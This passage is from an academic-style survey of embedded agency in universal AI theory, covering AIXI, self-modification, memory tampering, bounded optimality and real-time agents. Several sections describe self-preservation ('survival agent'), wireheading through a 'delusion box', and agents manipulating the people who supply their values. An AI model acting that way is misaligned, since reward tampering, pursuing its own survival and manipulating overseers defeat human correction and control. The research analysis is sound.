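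In the general model, where percepts may depend on the agent's actions in any way, a dualistic agent can reproduce the twins' behaviour. If it gives probability α to an environment that copies its action, the thresholds for cooperation are the same as before. It cooperates because it wrongly believes that its action causes the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues think the embedded agent's prior is easier to justify, since a universe with two identical agents is simple, whereas the copying environment is an ad hoc hypothesis.

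The general model also weakens the results about equilibrium. Its agents must learn how rewards work, and they may hold false beliefs about actions they never try, like the matching pennies players who were afraid to change their routines. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, belongs to some subjective embedded equilibrium. Convergence to such an equilibrium therefore rules out very little unless something also restricts the agents' priors or makes them explore. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting Thompson sampling to joint beliefs for later work.

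These agents predict themselves as part of the universe, but they still exchange actions and percepts with the rest of it through a fixed interface, and nothing that happens can alter their decision procedure. Wyeth and Hutter contrast them with Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded agents, which in the most extreme version are only a collection of bits in the environment's memory.

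## The agent's code, survival and reward as parts of the world

Like the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, AIXI has a decision procedure that nothing in its environment can alter. It plans as if it will keep choosing the best action until the end of its lifetime. Real agents run on brains or computers that an accident can damage, and their rewards arrive through equipment that they or others may be able to alter.

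### The anvil problem

The falling anvil in Arbital's example destroys the agent, so no percept follows. AIXI learns from a history in which every action has led to another percept, so it may treat the anvil as just another object to experiment with.

In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau, a computer scientist, points out that the standard model can represent part of this danger. If the robot's body counts as part of the environment, the agent can predict that the anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs, leaving it without rewards or any way to act. Orseau thinks the standard model is fairly safe to use as long as the robot's brain is unbreakable, does not age and is immune to drugs, heat and magnetic fields. Otherwise, the agent may later compute its actions differently than it assumed when planning.

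Suppose a delivery robot has ten deliveries left, each worth a reward of 1, and can take a shortcut that immediately earns an extra 3. The shortcut passes a magnet that would scramble the robot's program and leave it motionless, so taking it is worth only 3, while the ordinary route is worth 10. If the robot assumes that its program cannot change, it still values the ordinary route at 10 but values the shortcut at 3 + 10 = 13.

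AIXI does consider environments that model the magnet correctly, such as one in which the robot's actions have no effect after it passes the magnet. But before the robot reaches the magnet, this hypothesis predicts the same percepts as one in which the magnet is harmless. The robot could learn of the danger from seeing other robots break down, but only if its prior treats its own case as similar to theirs.

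### Code that the environment can read and write

Orseau and his co-author Mark Ring moved the agent into its environment one part at a time. In the standard model, the value of a policy π after a history h is

V(π, h) = Σ_a π(a | h) · Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · [u(hae) + V(π, hae)]

Here hae is the history extended by one action and percept, and u is the utility of that extended history, which may be just the latest reward. The formulas in this section leave out discount factors, and μ may be a mixture of environments. The same π appears on both sides because nothing can change it.

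*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) lets the agent modify its own code and lets the environment read that code but not write to it. The agent's action includes the policy π' it will use next, so V(π', hae) replaces V(π, hae) in the formula.

They use this model to study an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get more reward than it could in any other way if it permanently changes itself so that it can take only a default action. An agent that maximises utility should accept, but if it has misunderstood the offer, it will earn very little and be unable to correct the mistake.

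Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper from the same year, also let the environment write to the code. The agent can still propose its next policy as part of its action, but the environment determines which policy π' it actually gets:

V(π, h) = Σ_a π(a | h) · Σ_{e,π'} μ(e, π' | h, a) · [u(hae) + V(π', hae)]

An agent that plans with this formula evaluates the future by what π' would do, whereas AIXI assumes it will always take the best action. The robot would therefore value the shortcut at 3 + 0 = 3 and take the ordinary route.

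An environment with access to the agent's code can also discriminate against a particular agent. For every agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Therefore, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

Ring and Orseau also describe a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the original code and 0 otherwise. It can become too cautious to learn. If it comes to believe that an action will delete its code for one step, it will never take that action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

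### Memory that the environment can rewrite

In 2012, Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, considered an agent whose code is safe but whose memory is not. The environment's output is now the agent's next memory m', and the policy depends on the present memory m instead of the true history h:

V(π, h) = Σ_a π(a | m) · Σ_{m'} μ(m' | h, a) · [u(m') + V(π, ham')]

An agent can sometimes tell that its memory is false because the memory contains an action the agent would not have taken. The reality check of Alexander and colleagues uses the same test. But a false memory can pass this test if the agent would have chosen every action in it. For example, the environment could let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five from its memory, change the last remaining observation and continue from there.

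A reliable clock would let an agent detect steps missing from its memory, but not every forgery. In some environments, a reward-seeking agent's behaviour becomes predictable, and Orseau and Ring argue that the environment can then invent a complete history with the right length and actions. Encrypting the memory does not help in general, because the agent may be unable to write to it.

These environments also break the rule that there is always an optimal deterministic policy. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after every step without a reward. The first two steps give no reward, and each later step gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from its second action. A deterministic agent always takes the same action when its memory is the same, so it never gets a reward, while an agent that chooses by tossing a coin averages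 1/2 per step.

An agent that knows its memory may be false cannot be sure how many time steps have passed. Orseau and Ring propose that the agent judge each environment by how likely it is to produce the agent's current memory at any step, giving more weight to earlier steps.

### An agent computed by its environment

In the models so far, a separate computer of unlimited speed runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, also from 2012, first put both code and memory inside the environment and then removed the separate computer. The environment now computes the agent in the same way as it computes everything else, which leaves only one probability in the formula:

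V(π_1 … π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} μ(π_t | π_1 … π_{t−1}) · [u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t)]

In this formula, π_t is whatever bits occupy the agent's part of the environment at step t, rather than a function from histories to actions. Only the initial string π_1 can be chosen, and the best agent is the string of at most l bits with the highest V(π_1).

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells containing a pattern that they call its heart. Its utility is 1 for every step that the heart survives, but moving patterns called gliders may destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, so it may need to detect and avoid gliders. The agent need not contain a representation of this utility function, which is part of the definition of V.

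On this account, the programmers who write π_1 make the genuine choice, and they are part of the environment too. The formula does not have to specify how an agent should reason about itself, because it evaluates every possible initial string and selects the best, whether or not that string reasons about itself.

An agent that has to reason about itself from inside the world can go wrong. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a "procrastination paradox" that affects one model based on formal logic. Each version of the agent may put off an important task because it trusts the next version to make sure it gets done, so none of them ever does it.

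Wyeth and Hutter accept that this last model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau replies in the interview that the world really is like this. An artificial agent might copy itself or spread across many machines, which would make it hard to treat as one system with inputs and outputs. He blames any difficulty in working with the framework on the real world.

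The model may well state correctly what a programmer wants, but it offers little help in achieving it. It assigns a value to any string of bits, including one that behaves like a stone. To compare two programs, we would need to know μ, and Orseau and Ring admit that we have very little insight into the universe we live in. Any practical advice requires further assumptions about μ, such as that the agent's memory usually stays intact.

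### Missing probability as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that AIXI already has something like a concept of its own death. Its probabilities for the next percept, like joint AIXI's, may add up to less than 1, because no algorithm can identify in advance all the programs that will stop printing percepts. The missing probability is

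L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e μ(e | h, a)

If there are two possible percepts with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, for example, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability of death. An agent's policy gives an action only for histories that end in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

They proved that an agent values this outcome exactly as it would value entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The value is 0 because missing percepts add nothing to the expected total, not because anyone judged how bad death is. Whether death is attractive therefore depends on whether the other rewards are above or below 0.

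Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can rest, climb or jump. Resting is safe and earns 0.4 per step. Climbing earns 0.8 per step, but each time there is a 0.5 chance that the agent dies before getting the reward. Jumping is certain death. The value of always resting is 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4. The value of always climbing satisfies V = 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.9V), so V = 0.73. The table shows what happens if we subtract 1 from every reward, so that resting earns −0.6 and climbing −0.2:

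| Policy | Original rewards | Every reward lowered by 1 | Lowered by 1, with a death reward of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 4.00 | −6.00 | −6.00 |
| Always climb | 0.73 | −0.18 | −9.27 |
| Jump | 0 | 0 | −10.00 |

With the original rewards, resting is best and jumping is worst. Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the order because an agent that dies avoids the later deductions. If no probability were missing, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy by 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and leave the ranking unchanged. Adding an explicit death state with a reward of −1 per step, as in the last column, restores the original order.

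Martin and colleagues proved the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, since an agent that received them would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be difficult.

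An agent that does not know its environment becomes more confident that the environment is safe the longer it survives. Suppose it gives equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one kills it with probability 0.1 at each step and the other never does. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous environment odds of 0.9^20 (about 0.12) to 1, a probability of about 0.11. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death along its actual history falls towards zero even if the real risk never changes.

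The updating is sound. An onlooker who started with the same beliefs and watched the agent survive would also reach 0.11. But the onlooker could also learn from seeing the agent die, while the agent can only receive evidence of safety.

According to Martin and colleagues, AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal, because it can still believe that actions it doesn't take would kill it. If it never jumps off a cliff, its survival is no evidence about whether jumping is dangerous.

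### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. A program may stop printing percepts because it is stuck in an endless calculation, in which case it has failed to predict anything about the agent's future. Conversely, a program that simulates a fatal accident could go on printing blank percepts forever, so no probability would be missing.

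They propose treating missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the first percept could have any probability from 0.6 to 0.7, and the second any from 0.3 to 0.4. The agent then evaluates each policy by its worst case, as an infra-Bayesian agent does. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is to receive 0 forever, which has the same value as death in Martin and colleagues' account.

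The two interpretations differ if the lowest reward is not 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 pays 1, and action 2 pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of producing no percept. The reward at step t counts for 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If a missing percept means death, always taking action 2 is worth

Σ_t 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) · 2 = 2/3

If it means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step, because the environment gives no lower reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 2/3 + Σ_t 2^(−t) · (1 − 2^(−t)) = 4/3, so the agent should take action 2.

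The worst-case rule also prevents the reversal in the climbing example, if the original rewards can be as low as 0. When we lower every reward by 1, the worst case falls from 0 to −1 per step, which gives the same values as the last column of the table. AIXI's preference for death therefore depends on treating missing percepts as worth 0.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. Normalising the probabilities is another option, but it would ignore every program that stops, including any that correctly predicted the agent's death. Treating the end of percepts as death is right if the designer knows that percepts stop only when the agent is destroyed. In that case, she should also decide how bad death is, rather than let that depend on where zero falls on the reward scale.

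### The delusion box

The standard model treats the reward as something the environment sends and the agent cannot alter, except by doing what earns it. This assumption is harmless for a chess program that has no access to the system that records its wins. But a robot that can reach its own sensors and wiring may tamper with them to get the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, classify the opportunities for it along a spectrum that starts with AIXI and continues with agents partly embedded in their environments.

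Ring and Orseau represent all such shortcuts by a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. The inner environment produces an observation o'_t, but the agent receives

o_t = d_t(o'_t)

where d_t is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first, the box passes on every observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau argue informally that three of four kinds of agent would change this:

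| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in each percept | sets every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | observations that meet a fixed condition | produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | predicting the next observation correctly | produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | observations that rule out hypotheses | avoids using it consistently |

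The reward-seeking agent need not be certain that the box exists. Let p be its probability that there is one, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. It will therefore use the box as soon as

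p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 per step without the box will use it once p is above 2/3. If it expects 0.9, p must be above 0.91.

The goal-seeking agent may use the box at a much lower p, because its reward for reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. If it needed one step to produce the right observations with the box and five steps without it, it would use the box whenever p is above 2^(1−5) = 1/16.

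The knowledge-seeking agent resists the box because, as Orseau says in the interview, an agent cannot give itself new knowledge by faking it. It wrote the box's program, so it already knows what the box will show. The first version of the agent worked only in deterministic worlds, and could mistake noise for information and watch an untuned television for ever. Orseau, Hutter and Tor Lattimore later designed a version for worlds that involve chance. Such an agent is immune to the box because learning is its only goal, so the design does not help someone who needs an agent to do something else.

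When the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, a reward-seeking agent that uses the box to control its own rewards can gain only by surviving longer. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simple case, where the only alternative to its present code is a program that earns nothing, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. It can fake the reward and still receive accurate information about threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because the fake observations that serve their aims replace the real ones they need to survive.

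### Percepts or states of the world

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that agents can avoid deluding themselves if their utility depends on a model of the world and not directly on their observations. For a single choice, the two ways of evaluating an action are

Percepts: Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · u(e)

States: Σ_s P(s | h, a) · u(s)

where s is the state of the world after the action.

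Suppose a more intelligent thermostat can turn on the heating or hold a candle under its own sensor. Turning on the heating reduces its utility by 0.1 and has a 0.9 chance of making the room warm. The candle always produces a warm reading but leaves the room cold, and the thermostat knows this before it acts. If it gets a utility of 1 for a warm reading, heating has an expected utility of 0.8 and the candle has 1. If it gets a utility of 1 for a warm room instead, heating still has an expected utility of 0.8, but the candle has 0.

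A designer who defines utility over percepts does not need to know how the agent will represent the world. She only has to specify a signal, and she can check that the agent receives it. This works well as long as the agent cannot produce the signal without doing the task.

To define utility over states, the designer must find "room temperature" in a model that the agent has learned and may later replace with a better one. Two models may predict the same percepts but differ on whether the room is warm. No observation could then settle which action is better, so the agent's choice would depend on its prior. The agent would have no reason to deceive itself, but it could still be wrong about the room, for instance if someone else held the candle or tampered with its memory.

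The contrast is less sharp mathematically than it seems. If the prior is fixed, the history determines the probability of every state, so we can rewrite a utility over states as a utility over histories:

U(h) = Σ_s P(s | h) · u(s)

Wyeth and Hutter's generalised version of AIXI can maximise any continuous utility function over histories, without a reward signal. The thermostat's history includes its own use of the candle, so such a function can score a warm reading lower when the candle caused it. The delusion box defeats utility functions that take the latest reward or observation at face value. A function that takes the actions into account can avoid this problem, but the designer must supply either a good model of the world or a list of every way to cheat.

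Even an agent that values states of the world may have reason to tamper with the source of its values. If it learns what to value from people's judgements, it might find it easier to change the people than to satisfy them. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* takes up this problem, which Hutter had raised earlier. Hibbard's book proposes a utility function that evaluates the world at one time from the point of view of people at another. An agent that judged next year's world by the values people hold today would gain nothing by manipulating them in the meantime. But it would also disregard any good reasons they found for changing their minds, unless somebody updated the date from which it takes their values.

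## Time, computation and memory

In the standard loop, the environment stays the same while the agent decides what to do, computation uses no resources, and the agent remembers its whole history. These assumptions are nearly true of correspondence chess, but an omelet can burn while the cook decides when to fold it.

### Thinking while the world moves

In Hutter's version of the loop, the agent and the environment are two computers, and each stops while the other calculates. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers call this arrangement locally synchronous in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*. The agent cannot tell whether its latest percept took a second or a billion years to produce.

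They propose a globally synchronous alternative, in which the agent and the environment run on the same clock. Each is a Moore machine, a device with finitely many states that reads one symbol and writes one symbol in every cycle. The agent can spend many cycles on a calculation, but the environment keeps reading whatever the agent last wrote. Finding the same action sooner can therefore improve the agent's results, whereas under turn-taking it makes no difference.

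If choosing an action always takes the same amount of time, the standard model needs only a small change. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent exactly one time step. While action a moves the environment from state s to state s', the agent uses s and a to choose its next action a'. The probability that the next state and action will be s' and a' is therefore

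P(s' | s, a) · π(a' | s, a)

They proved that this is equivalent to turn-taking in an environment whose state includes the action already under way. Conversely, the real-time model can represent a turn-taking game if we add one bit to the state to record whose turn it is. The history-based function μ can already represent a fixed delay, because the percept e_t may depend on a_{t−1} instead of a_t.

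The delay still makes learning harder, because the agent has to discover that its actions take effect one step late. Ramstedt and Pal tested Soft Actor-Critic, a leading algorithm at the time, and it did worse with the delay than under turn-taking. They then designed an algorithm that uses the known delay, and it did better.

Producing actions more often does not remove the delay between observation and action. If a neural network has N layers that each take time δ, and the layers work in parallel on successive observations, the network can produce an action every δ. But *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that each action still depends on an observation that is Nδ old. With ten layers of 10 milliseconds each, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would steer by an observation made three metres back. Large models that control robots have the same problem,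 and *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that ignoring it can make them much less reliable.

An agent may also be able to choose how long to think. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. Its agent has a fast policy that reacts at once and a slow planner that searches through possible continuations. At each decision, a small network picks a planning time of one to four frames. The fast policy plays until the last of these frames, when the agent takes the planner's chosen action.

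Deciding how long to think also takes time, which could lead to a regress. Muppidi and colleagues avoid it in practice by training the small network in advance and making it much cheaper to run than the planner. The table compares its scores with those of the best fixed planning time:

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Chosen at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
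| Snake | 14.9 | 16.5 |

The planner ran the same number of simulations per frame in every case, so the improvement came from when the agent planned, not from more computation. In Tetris, the agent planned longer on crowded boards, where a badly placed piece does the most damage. In Pac-Man, it planned longest when the ghosts were far away, because a nearby ghost left no time to plan. The planner had a perfect simulator of each game, which a kitchen robot would not have.

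*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on DeepSeek's language models. The games advanced one step each time the model had generated a set number of tokens, the units of text it produces. An agent that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 when it had 4,000, because it was following plans for positions that no longer existed. An agent that kept its reasoning short enough to act at every step coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

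A third agent combined the two methods. One model planned in the background while another used the unfinished plan and the latest observation to choose actions. The agent's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder.

The standard loop can describe all these agents if we make its time steps short enough and include an action that means "nothing new yet". Any program running on a given machine then implements a policy, including a program that always answers too late. But the standard model does not specify which policies a given machine can carry out.

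### The best program for a machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, considers the agent function, the program, and the machine that runs the program. A program l running on a machine M implements a policy π_{l,M}, which specifies what the agent does at each moment, even while it is still calculating. Only some policies are feasible on M, and even a computable policy may not be, because M must produce each action on time, not just eventually.

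A perfectly rational agent has the best of all policies. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program that its machine can run:

l* = argmax_l Σ_μ P(μ) · V(π_{l,M}, μ)

The sum averages over the environments the agent may face. An agent's score still depends only on its behaviour, as in the standard model, but the formula restricts the choice to policies that the machine can carry out.

Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with two other standards. The first requires only that a program eventually find the action that would have been best when it started, and a chess program that meets it might take 10^50 times too long. The second requires an agent to find the best combination of calculation and action for each decision, but this search may be harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids the regress of calculating how to calculate because the designer chooses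 the whole program beforehand.

To illustrate the definition, they use three procedures with these run times and expected rewards:

- quick: 2 seconds, 0.2
- medium: 5 seconds, 0.5
- thorough: 7 seconds, 0.7

Suppose the procedures read the address on a letter, and the machine must act when the next letter arrives, which is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten seconds. It uses the best answer it has by then and earns nothing if it has none. The thorough procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium one is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second column of figures shows what happens if the machine is twice as fast:

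| Program | Original machine | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Thorough only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

No sequence of these procedures is worth more than 0.25 on the original machine or 0.455 on the faster one. The medium procedure is better than the thorough one on the original machine but worse on the faster one, so which is better depends on the machine. A policy that gave the thorough answer immediately would be worth 0.7, but neither machine can carry it out with these procedures.

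A sequence of procedures can also do better than any one procedure alone. Russell and Subramanian found that, in a simulated mail-sorting facility, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra hardware.

They also describe a "universal" program for cases where the designer does not know the deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. Suppose another program has an answer after t seconds. The first of these deadlines to reach t is at most 2t, and running all the programs up to and including that one takes less than 4t in total. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program therefore has an answer at least as good by time t. It still needs a stopping condition, either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a target for how good its answer should be.

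A program that meets the definition of bounded optimality can be hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, but nobody knows which. Russell and Subramanian found provably optimal programs only for agents that run simple procedures in sequence.

### Computational dualism

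Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the idea of an intelligent program is flawed. Researchers imagine software acting on the world through hardware, just as Descartes imagined an immaterial mind controlling a body through the pineal gland. Bennett writes the outcome as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it and f₃ is the world. Because the outcome also depends on f₂, he concludes that any claim about the performance of f₁ alone is subjective.

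His main example is AIXI, which favours environments with short programs. A program's length depends on the universal computer U that runs it. The choice of U matters little for pure prediction, because a different U changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But an agent that chooses its actions may never correct a bad prior. If U gives the shortest programs to environments that punish any change of routine, AIXI, like the matching pennies players, may never try anything else. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI is the most intelligent policy by Legg and Hutter's measure only if AIXI and the measure use the same U.

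This is a serious problem for AIXI, but it concerns the agent's prior, not its hardware. U is part of AIXI's definition, and once U is fixed, AIXI is a particular function from histories to actions. That function earns the same reward in a given environment no matter what hardware computes it.

Bennett's charge is more accurate of programs. The medium and thorough procedures swap ranks when the machine's speed doubles, and the same string of bits may do something quite different on another kind of processor. Claims about performance need not be subjective, however, because Russell and Subramanian's V depends on the program, the machine and the environments, and anyone who knows all three can calculate it. Russell and Subramanian keep the agent separate from its environment, so a theory can avoid this form of dualism without giving up the standard model.

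Bennett's own theory treats the mind as part of the environment. It starts from a set of possible states of the world and a finite vocabulary of facts that may hold in them, such as everything that can be true of one particular computer. A task specifies which outputs are correct for which inputs. The learner picks the "weakest" of the policies that fit the examples so far, meaning the one compatible with the most possible descriptions. Bennett reports that weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones in experiments, and he cites a proof that no other criterion learns from fewer examples.

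The proof assumes that all tasks expressible in the vocabulary are equally likely. Bennett defends this by arguing that the environment favors no goal over another, but a different vocabulary makes a different set of tasks equally likely. Reaching his upper bound on intelligence would require searching infinitely many vocabularies for the best one. The choice of vocabulary thus raises much the same difficulty as the choice of U.

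### Small agents in large worlds

AIXI can consider every computable environment because it has unlimited memory. A real agent may have too little memory to represent even the policy that would be best for it. According to the "big world hypothesis", such an agent should keep adjusting to its present circumstances instead of looking for a permanent solution.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit from the agent's place in the world. The paper's environment is like the Game of Life, which Orseau and Ring also used. It can run any program, and each cell changes according to the cells around it. The agent is a finite patch of cells, with some for input, some for output and the rest for its internal state. If outside influences reach the internal cells only through the input cells, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory in a partially observable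 environment with infinitely many states, so the standard model can describe this embedded agent exactly.

A patch with finitely many states cannot produce every possible behaviour. To measure how well an agent uses what it has, Lewandowski and colleagues define its interactivity over the next T steps as

I_T = K(b_t … b_{t+T−1}) − K(b_t … b_{t+T−1} | b_0 … b_{t−1})

Here b_t is the observation and action at step t, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. In the second term, that program can use the agent's past as input. Interactivity is high when future behaviour is complex but follows from the past. An agent that repeats one action in an unchanging world scores close to 0 because its future is simple, and so does an agent that tosses coins, because its past does not help to predict the results.

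The capacity theorem states that the highest interactivity an agent can achieve is roughly proportional to its capacity C, the amount of internal state it has available:

αC − O(1) < max I_T ≤ C + O(1)

The number α is a fraction below 1, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on the agent. For the lower bound, the agent uses part of its capacity to store its past and the rest to search for a future that is complex but predictable from that past. The proof of the upper bound assumes that an agent cannot generate behaviour more complex than itself.

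That assumption is doubtful when observations come from outside. Suppose an agent's observations repeat the same million random bits. Even a tiny agent that does nothing would have an interactivity of about a million after the first pass, so the bound holds only if the constant is large enough to cover the world's complexity. Lewandowski and colleagues also propose, as a speculative thesis, that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting. But an agent that memorised a thousand random bits and then recited them would score about a thousand, which seems too high for such simple behaviour.

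Interactivity is generally impossible to compute, so their learning algorithm estimates it by comparing the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If an agent stops updating its predictor, the two are identical and the agent scores 0. This supports their second theorem, that it is never optimal to stop learning, but it also shows that the result follows largely from how the measure is defined.

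In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. Networks made of linear layers sustained their interactivity, and larger ones reached higher levels of it. Networks with the usual nonlinear units collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern.

### Using the world as memory

Small agents can compensate for a poor memory by leaving information in their surroundings. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees a different one occurred earlier. For example, a reader who finds a folded corner in her book knows that she once saw the page unfolded.

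If a history contains an artifact and the earlier observation it refers to, we can provably delete that observation without losing any information about what comes next. The proof assumes that the artifact also reveals when the observation occurred, which a folded page corner usually does not.

An agent that remembers everything has no use for folded corners. To show that they help an agent with limited capacity, Martin, Mince and colleagues trained simple learners to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. The learners saw only nearby squares and acted on the current image alone. Capacity was the number of adjustable weights for each action:

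| Visible path | Weights per action | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 184 |
| none | 64 | 1,921 |
| shortest path to the goal | 16 | 6,467 |
| none | 400 | 6,434 |
| the agent's own fading trail | 256 | 7,599 |

A learner with 16 weights and a visible path did better than one with 64 weights and no path. But someone else had drawn that path, so it worked more like a map than a record of the learner's past. The fading trail is better evidence of external memory because the learner made it by moving. The learner was not specifically rewarded for leaving or following a trail.

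### The absent-minded driver

Some agents have neither a memory of the past nor an external record of it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced an example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver must take the second exit from a motorway to get home, but the two exits look identical, and at the second he will not remember passing the first. He gets a payoff of 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second and 1 if he drives past both.

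Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, independently, his expected payoff is

(1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. An agent that forgets can gain by randomising, as in Orseau and Ring's example of an agent whose memory keeps resetting.

A policy in the standard model is a function of the whole history, so it can treat the two exits differently. The history at the first exit is "exit", and at the second it is "exit, continue, exit". The best policy continues after the first history and leaves after the second, which earns 4. The standard definition doesn't require a policy to give the same action probabilities after both histories, so we have to add that rule to represent the driver. If he could drop a breadcrumb at the first exit, the two observations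 would differ and he could earn 4.

We could instead let him choose p once, before he sets out, and have the environment apply it at each exit. This makes the environment policy-dependent and gives the right plan. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the link between his two decisions comes only from his imperfect memory, so the case resembles Newcomb's problem but has no predictor. But choosing p in advance does not settle how he should reason once he is on the road.

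Piccione and Rubinstein argue that the driver may want to change his plan at an exit. Suppose first that he cannot randomise, so his best plan is to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he expects from continuing. He wants to abandon his plan even though he has learned nothing new and his preferences are the same. But if he infers that he would also have left at the first exit, he must be at the first exit now, so he should continue. The notes *paradox of the absentminded driver* quote this argument, which Piccione and Rubinstein call circular.

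Allowing him to randomise does not remove the conflict if he reconsiders his whole policy on the road. With p = 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so an exit he comes to is the first with probability 3/5. If he keeps this probability fixed and considers continuing with a new probability q from now on, he expects

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q)

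This is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, so he seems to have a reason to leave more often than he planned.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. At any exit, the driver controls only what he does there. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as given, though he can expect to reason in the same way at both. If he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, his options are worth

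leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continue: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Since the options are equally good, he has no reason to change his plan. In Bell and colleagues' terms, the plan is ratifiable, and no plan with a different value of p is.

Aumann and colleagues seem right about this calculation. The figure of 1.8 depends on applying q at both exits while keeping a probability of 3/5 that came from p. If the driver continued with probability 1/3 at both exits, he would reach the second exit less often and earn only 1 per trip. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that they aimed to expose problems in the usual model of imperfect recall. The dispute supports them on that point, because the model does not specify whether a driver who reconsiders is choosing one action or a whole policy.

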